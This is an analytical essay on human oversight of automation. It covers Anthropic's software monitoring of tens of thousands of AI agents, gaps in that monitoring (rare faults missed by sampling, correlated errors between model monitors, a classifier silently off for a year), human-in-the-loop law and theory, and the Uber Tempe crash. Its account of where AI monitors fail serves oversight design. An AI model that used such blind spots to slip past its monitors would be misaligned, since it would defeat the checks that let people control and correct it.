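In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It also covers how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

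Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic measured none at AL5.

The company used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. These records may omit human work that nobody wrote down, such as a corridor conversation that changed the plan. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, rating errors probably don't explain all of the rise since February, but the 26% figure is less certain than it looks. It also reveals little about the quality of supervision, because a person supervising at AL4 could read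 every line or only glance at the result.

Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers can't follow how it reached them.

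### Monitoring moves to software

About 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. Its monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If people had spent five seconds on each decision, the company would have needed about 8,700 of them working full time. It uses software for nearly all of this checking instead, as Mint's figures show:

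| Stage | Who or what checks | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Software checks every action, usually within seconds | More than 1 billion decisions in August |
| Before an action | Software blocks some of them | One in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month |
| After the work | Software flags records of agents' work for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| After the work | People examine the highest-priority cases | About 50 a week |

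People therefore see about one flagged record in 2,000. Business Today reports that the software flags one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million records overall. At this point fan-out is no longer much of a limit, because a few people can "supervise" any number of agents as long as software selects the 50 cases they see.

This arrangement has advantages besides cost. Software can check actions before they happen, at any hour and across tens of thousands of agents. It may also be better at the job than a person clicking through requests. Until recently, Claude Code asked its user for permission before most actions. Anthropic compared this with an automatic check, using 1,053 paid testers. The blog post *approval is not oversight*, from the software company Unless, reports that the testers approved 97 per cent of requests and caught 13.6 per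 cent of the dangerous commands, while the software caught 89 per cent. The software blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the software would have allowed.

Those figures fit together if the trial contained about 1,053 dangerous commands, one for each tester. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | About 137 | 6 |
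| Person approved | 800 | About 110 |

By this calculation, adding a person to the software would have raised the share caught from 89 per cent to just under 90, and roughly 110 dangerous commands would still have got past both. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because users prefer an agent that interrupts them less. The catch rate also doesn't show how many safe commands the software blocks, and software that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Still, the difference between 89 and 13.6 per cent is so large that it is hard to argue for asking users about every action. The automatic check has been the default for most paying users since 14 August, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026).

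### Alerts, samples and summaries

People who no longer check every action have to work from something smaller, and each of the usual choices hides something.

Alerts show supervisors the cases that the software flags as suspicious. If it raises too many, people stop reading them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which teams that defend computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, left 67 per cent unaddressed and considered 83 per cent false. If the software raises very few alerts, people can read them all, but they learn nothing about the cases it missed.

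Reviewers can measure how often the software misses common faults by reading a random sample of records, but they are unlikely to find rare faults this way. Suppose one record in 10,000 contains something seriously wrong that the monitor didn't flag. A reviewer who reads 50 records at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding such a record. She would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

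Summaries let one person follow the work of many agents. But when software writes the summary, the reader understands only what the summary contains, as with the tools that Hollnagel and Woods called interpreters. Conklin and colleagues mention the one long-term study of analysts using language models in a working security centre. That study recommended that the software present evidence instead of recommendations.

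Their own paper proposes a way to combine these methods on a submarine. One sailor would watch for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while also managing contacts and planning the use of weapons. The software would estimate how busy the sailor was from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would then choose one of four responses to each suspicious event: handle it and keep a record, show the sailor the single riskiest step in the software's reasoning, show all the reasoning, or send the event to experts on shore if the submarine could communicate. The software would show fewer minor events when the sailor was busy and more when the network was more exposed to attack.

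Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever the software shows. They require the software to keep every event it handled alone, so that somebody can later examine the decision to hide it. The software must also make the sailor review some events at regular intervals, whether or not they look risky. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that a submarine's depth or surroundings predict how well its crew review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

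### Shared errors and unchecked monitors

A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far people and models do this. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people, voting, got 62.5 per cent right. Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent. (The researchers chose questions that models find difficult, so these scores don't show how models do in general.)

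The errors of people and models had a correlation of about 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. The difference matters when one model monitors another. If two checkers each miss a share *m* of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation *r*, then

share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two models check for harmful actions, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, 4.7 per cent get past both, and with a correlation of 0.60, 6.4 per cent do. The second model still helps, but far less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

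People and software make different errors, which is a reason to keep people in the system, but this helps little if the people catch almost nothing that the software misses. In the Claude Code trial, the testers caught only six of the roughly 116 commands that the software missed. A specialist with an afternoon to examine one flagged case might do much better than a user with a stream of requests, though neither study tested that.

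People's errors also became more like the model's when the model helped them. Without help, Shi's groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When people chose from a list of answers that Sonnet had suggested, this fell to 20.6 per cent, even though they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. The researchers didn't design this as a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. A second kind of help, from Gemini, had a similar result. The researchers also tried using software to decide whether to trust the person or the model on each question. Across 260 versions, even the best method for each scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever of the two was better overall. People and models could in principle correct each other's errors, but the researchers didn't find a reliable way to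 use this.

A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a stopped monitor raises no alerts, just like one with nothing to report. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly found that one of its safety classifiers had not run for about a year on conversations the company was collecting from contractors. A setting meant for internal testing had switched off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the gap. A later search of the conversations found no serious misuse.

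Companies can guard against this by sending the monitor examples it should catch, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. A silent monitor fails such a test at once. The test can also measure how often a working monitor misses the kinds of problems the test's designers thought to include. Somebody outside the team has to look for the kinds they didn't think of, and Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

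## What does a human in the loop guarantee, and who is blamed when it fails?

When people object to automation, officials and companies often reply that a person still decides, as the FAA does about its traffic-planning tool SMART. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes "human in the loop" as an assurance that human judgement can always override automation (University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*). But engineers, soldiers, programmers and lawyers use the phrase for quite different arrangements, so whether a person can override the automation depends on which arrangement is meant.

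### One phrase, several arrangements

In control engineering, the loop is the cycle of measuring a process, comparing the measurement with a goal and acting on the difference. In the 1940s, engineers designing gun-aiming equipment began to describe the gunner mathematically, as one component of such a loop. A human in the loop, in this sense, is someone the process can't run without, such as an operator who controls the level of liquid in a tank by turning a valve by hand.

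In simulation, "human in the loop" means that real people operate a simulated system. The FAA has used this method to see how air traffic controllers cope with new automated procedures. It exposes human errors that a purely computed simulation would miss, though nobody can repeat a session exactly. The operators are there for researchers to observe and have no safety role.

In weapons policy, "human in the loop" came to describe a safeguard. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty used the term for weapons that fire only on a person's command. It distinguished these from "human on the loop" weapons, which fire by themselves unless a person overrides them, and from weapons that fire with no human involvement. But requiring a person's command may add little protection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen,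 after their system classified it as an anti-radar missile. The crew gave the order to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

In machine learning, the humans in the loop label examples or correct a model's answers so that engineers can train a better version. They influence how the model behaves, but they may have finished their work months before it recommends a treatment for a particular patient. A hospital that buys software with "a human in the loop" therefore needs to ask who that human is and when they are involved.

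Whether a person is involved in a decision can determine which legal rules apply. The EU's data protection regulation restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. An agency can technically avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "accept".

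When somebody offers a human in the loop as a safeguard, they may mean any of four arrangements:

| The person | If the person does nothing | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The action doesn't happen | The person approves without checking |
| Can veto an action | It goes ahead after a delay | The delay is too short, or the person is busy |
| Can stop the system | It keeps running | Nobody notices the problem, or stopping causes a new one |
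| Is present | It keeps running | The person has no practical way to change the outcome |

Strictly speaking, only someone who approves each action is in the loop. Someone who can veto an action or stop the system is on the loop, and someone who is merely present may be neither.

Some regulators try to detect approval without real review by looking at how often people disagree with the software. Green cites British and European guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers almost always agree with the software. But a reviewer who accepts 99 per cent of recommendations may be approving them unread, or the software may be right that often. An organisation can find out which by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewer catches.

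### What the person needs

Someone whose job is to catch the software's mistakes needs five things:

- information about the process, including some that doesn't come from the software;
- time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is done;
- competence to recognise a wrong output and know what to do instead;
- authority to change the outcome;
- freedom from penalty for disagreeing.

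Even small penalties for overriding the software can matter. A child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a rule that Green suggests evaluating. The rule may prevent careless overrides, but a busy employee can also save herself work by agreeing with the software.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, shows that some of these conditions can hold while others fail. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators believed there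 was too much water and cut back the pumps, and much of the core melted.

| Condition | When the operators cut back the pumps |
|---|---|
| Information | No instrument measured the water level in the core. A connected tank was full, which suggested that the core was covered. A light showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. |
| Time | They had minutes for the first decision, with many alarms sounding. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. |
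| Competence | Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and misled the operators there, but nobody had passed on the lesson. |
| Authority | They could override the automatic safety system, and did. |
| Freedom from penalty | Unclear for this decision, though Elish cites accounts of managers who treated safety rules as empty formalities. |

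Elish writes that the operators lacked the information or authority to correct the problem. They had little say over maintenance, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. But the operators had full authority over the pumps, and using it without the right information turned a minor fault into a major accident. Giving a person the power to intervene can therefore make a system less safe if they lack the other things on the list.

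### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that helps to run electricity and water supplies or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in the necessary measures where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using the system, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

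- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The list combines several arrangements, since disregarding a recommendation is different from stopping a machine. It also requires the system to stop in a safe state. An infusion pump that simply cut off a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure would not meet that requirement.

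A provider could address automation bias with a training video or a warning on the screen. But people can know about the bias and still show it, like the pilots who shut down an engine on a false warning after saying they would not. Article 14 calls for "effective" oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time they should have or protects them from being penalised for disagreeing with the software. A hospital could appoint a qualified doctor with full authority to reject the software's advice but give her only 20 seconds per patient.

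For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two people who start from the same match may make the same mistake.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI in aircraft, cars or ships, which have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

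Providers originally had to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Nobody can yet tell from experience whether Article 14 improves oversight.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that people are mostly unable to oversee government algorithms in the way that policies require. In Green's view, these policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt bad software, by creating false confidence that somebody will catch its mistakes.

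Besides the experiments on automation bias, Green draws on evidence from policing and the courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. By contrast, American judges in several places often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, so courts detained more people. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations don't reliably help, and in some of the studies Green cites, they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

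This evidence is strong on the police but more mixed on the judges. Calling the judges' overrides harmful assumes that the recommendations were better, but a judge may have had a reason that the risk score left out. Treating people with the same score differently by race is harder to explain innocently. Green also cites one encouraging result, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

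Green uses the case of Eric Loomis to show how oversight legitimises flawed software. A Wisconsin court sentenced Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores as long as judges used their own discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

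In another example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called their investigation "sloppy", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use the system.

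Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green wants it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would test this first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion, Green accepts that it should make most or all of the decision, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. Aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion when they told pilots to obey collision-avoidance commands.

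Part of this proposal is familiar, since aircraft already need approval before they carry passengers. But approval protects people only if somebody tests the assumptions about the operator, and Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots poorly for the 737 MAX.

### Replies to Green

One reply is to improve oversight, for instance by asking people for their own judgement before they see the software's. Green says this might work, which is an open empirical question, but doubts that it can fully solve the problem. Overseers have to check software that an agency adopted because it outperforms people. Agencies also want both consistent rules and individual discretion. Even perfect oversight would make it easier to defend software that serves an unjust purpose, such as excessive surveillance.

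The last two doubts matter less for an infusion pump or a collision-avoidance system, because everyone agrees on what these devices should do. The first doubt applies fully unless the overseer can check the software against separate evidence, as the nurse can with a patient's weight.

Lawyers such as Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban put more weight on contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. Someone refused a benefit often knows facts that neither the software nor the official has. Green objects that people must then seek a remedy after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The objection is even stronger in safety-critical work, because an appeal can't undo a collision. Contestability is more useful when there is time to challenge a decision before it is carried out, such as when a patient questions a proposed operation.

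A third reply is that a person may be worth having for reasons other than catching errors. In 2023 Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed several, including slowing a process down, treating people with dignity and having somebody to hold responsible. They want lawmakers to state which of these purposes a person serves, and to regulate the person and the machine together. Stating the purpose would help with Green's complaint that oversight policies have no clear measure of success. For example, a person who only has to explain a decision to a patient doesn't need to outperform the software.

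Responsibility can also give workers some influence over design. The French air traffic controllers Mackay studied could reject systems they disliked, partly because they would be held responsible for an accident. When workers have no such influence, making them responsible only determines who is blamed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

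Her main evidence is how people explained accidents. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. An Associated Press report on the official findings also led with the operators' mistakes, and mentioned only at the end that the control room's design made it hard to tell what was happening. American reports on Air France 447 similarly focused on the pilots.

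Elish also identifies US regulations as a cause, because they make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when it can't continue. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

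Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public heard about them almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

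Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs. She also studied perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Official investigators often consider more causes than news coverage does. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, for example, criticised the plant's management as well as its operators.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. A few days later, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Elish discusses the case as a likely moral crumple zone, but she wrote before investigators had published their full findings.

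Those findings appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
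| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer; the car is travelling at 39 miles an hour |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The design relied on the operator to act during the delay but didn't alert her when it began.

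Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but its records showed she hadn't. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

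Uber had also removed several protections. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests, because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below ten miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

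The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and safety culture as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The legal consequences were uneven. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber redesigned the software because of its failures. In a simulation of the crash,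 the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

The moral crumple zone describes this legal outcome better than it describes Vasquez's position. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view of the danger. She had practised for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and could take control by braking or steering. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and research predicts that people will monitor a reliable system badly. But she was streaming a programme when her job was to watch the road, which is harder to excuse than letting her mind wander.

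It was therefore reasonable to hold her responsible. But the criminal case left out the people who had decided to rely on one poorly supervised operator and to switch off the Volvo's braking. They had more control than she did over how much harm one person's inattention could cause. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, kept the Volvo's braking on and installed cameras that sent an alert when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

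Blame can shift onto people even when a car has no operator. Elish noticed that other drivers repeatedly rear-ended Google's test cars, and that Google blamed those drivers. She suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected, in which case both the cars and the drivers contributed to the crashes. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often driverless cars and human drivers brake unexpectedly in the same traffic.
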